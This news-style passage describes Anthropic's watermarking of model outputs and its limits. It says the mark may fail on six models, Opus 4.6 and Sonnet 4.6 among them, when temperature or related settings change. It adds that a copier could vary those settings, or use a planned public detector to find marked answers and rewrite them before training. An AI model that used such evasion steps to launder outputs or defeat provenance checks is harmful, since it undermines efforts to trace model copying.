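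Future disputes could be different, since Anthropic is now adding the watermark to older models. But for six of them, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic warns that the text may not reliably carry the watermark if a customer changes the temperature or two related settings. A copier could change these settings for every query. Anthropic also said in August that it would soon offer a public service for detecting the watermark. This could let outsiders check a claim without relying on Anthropic's word, but a copier could also use it to find marked answers and rewrite them before training.
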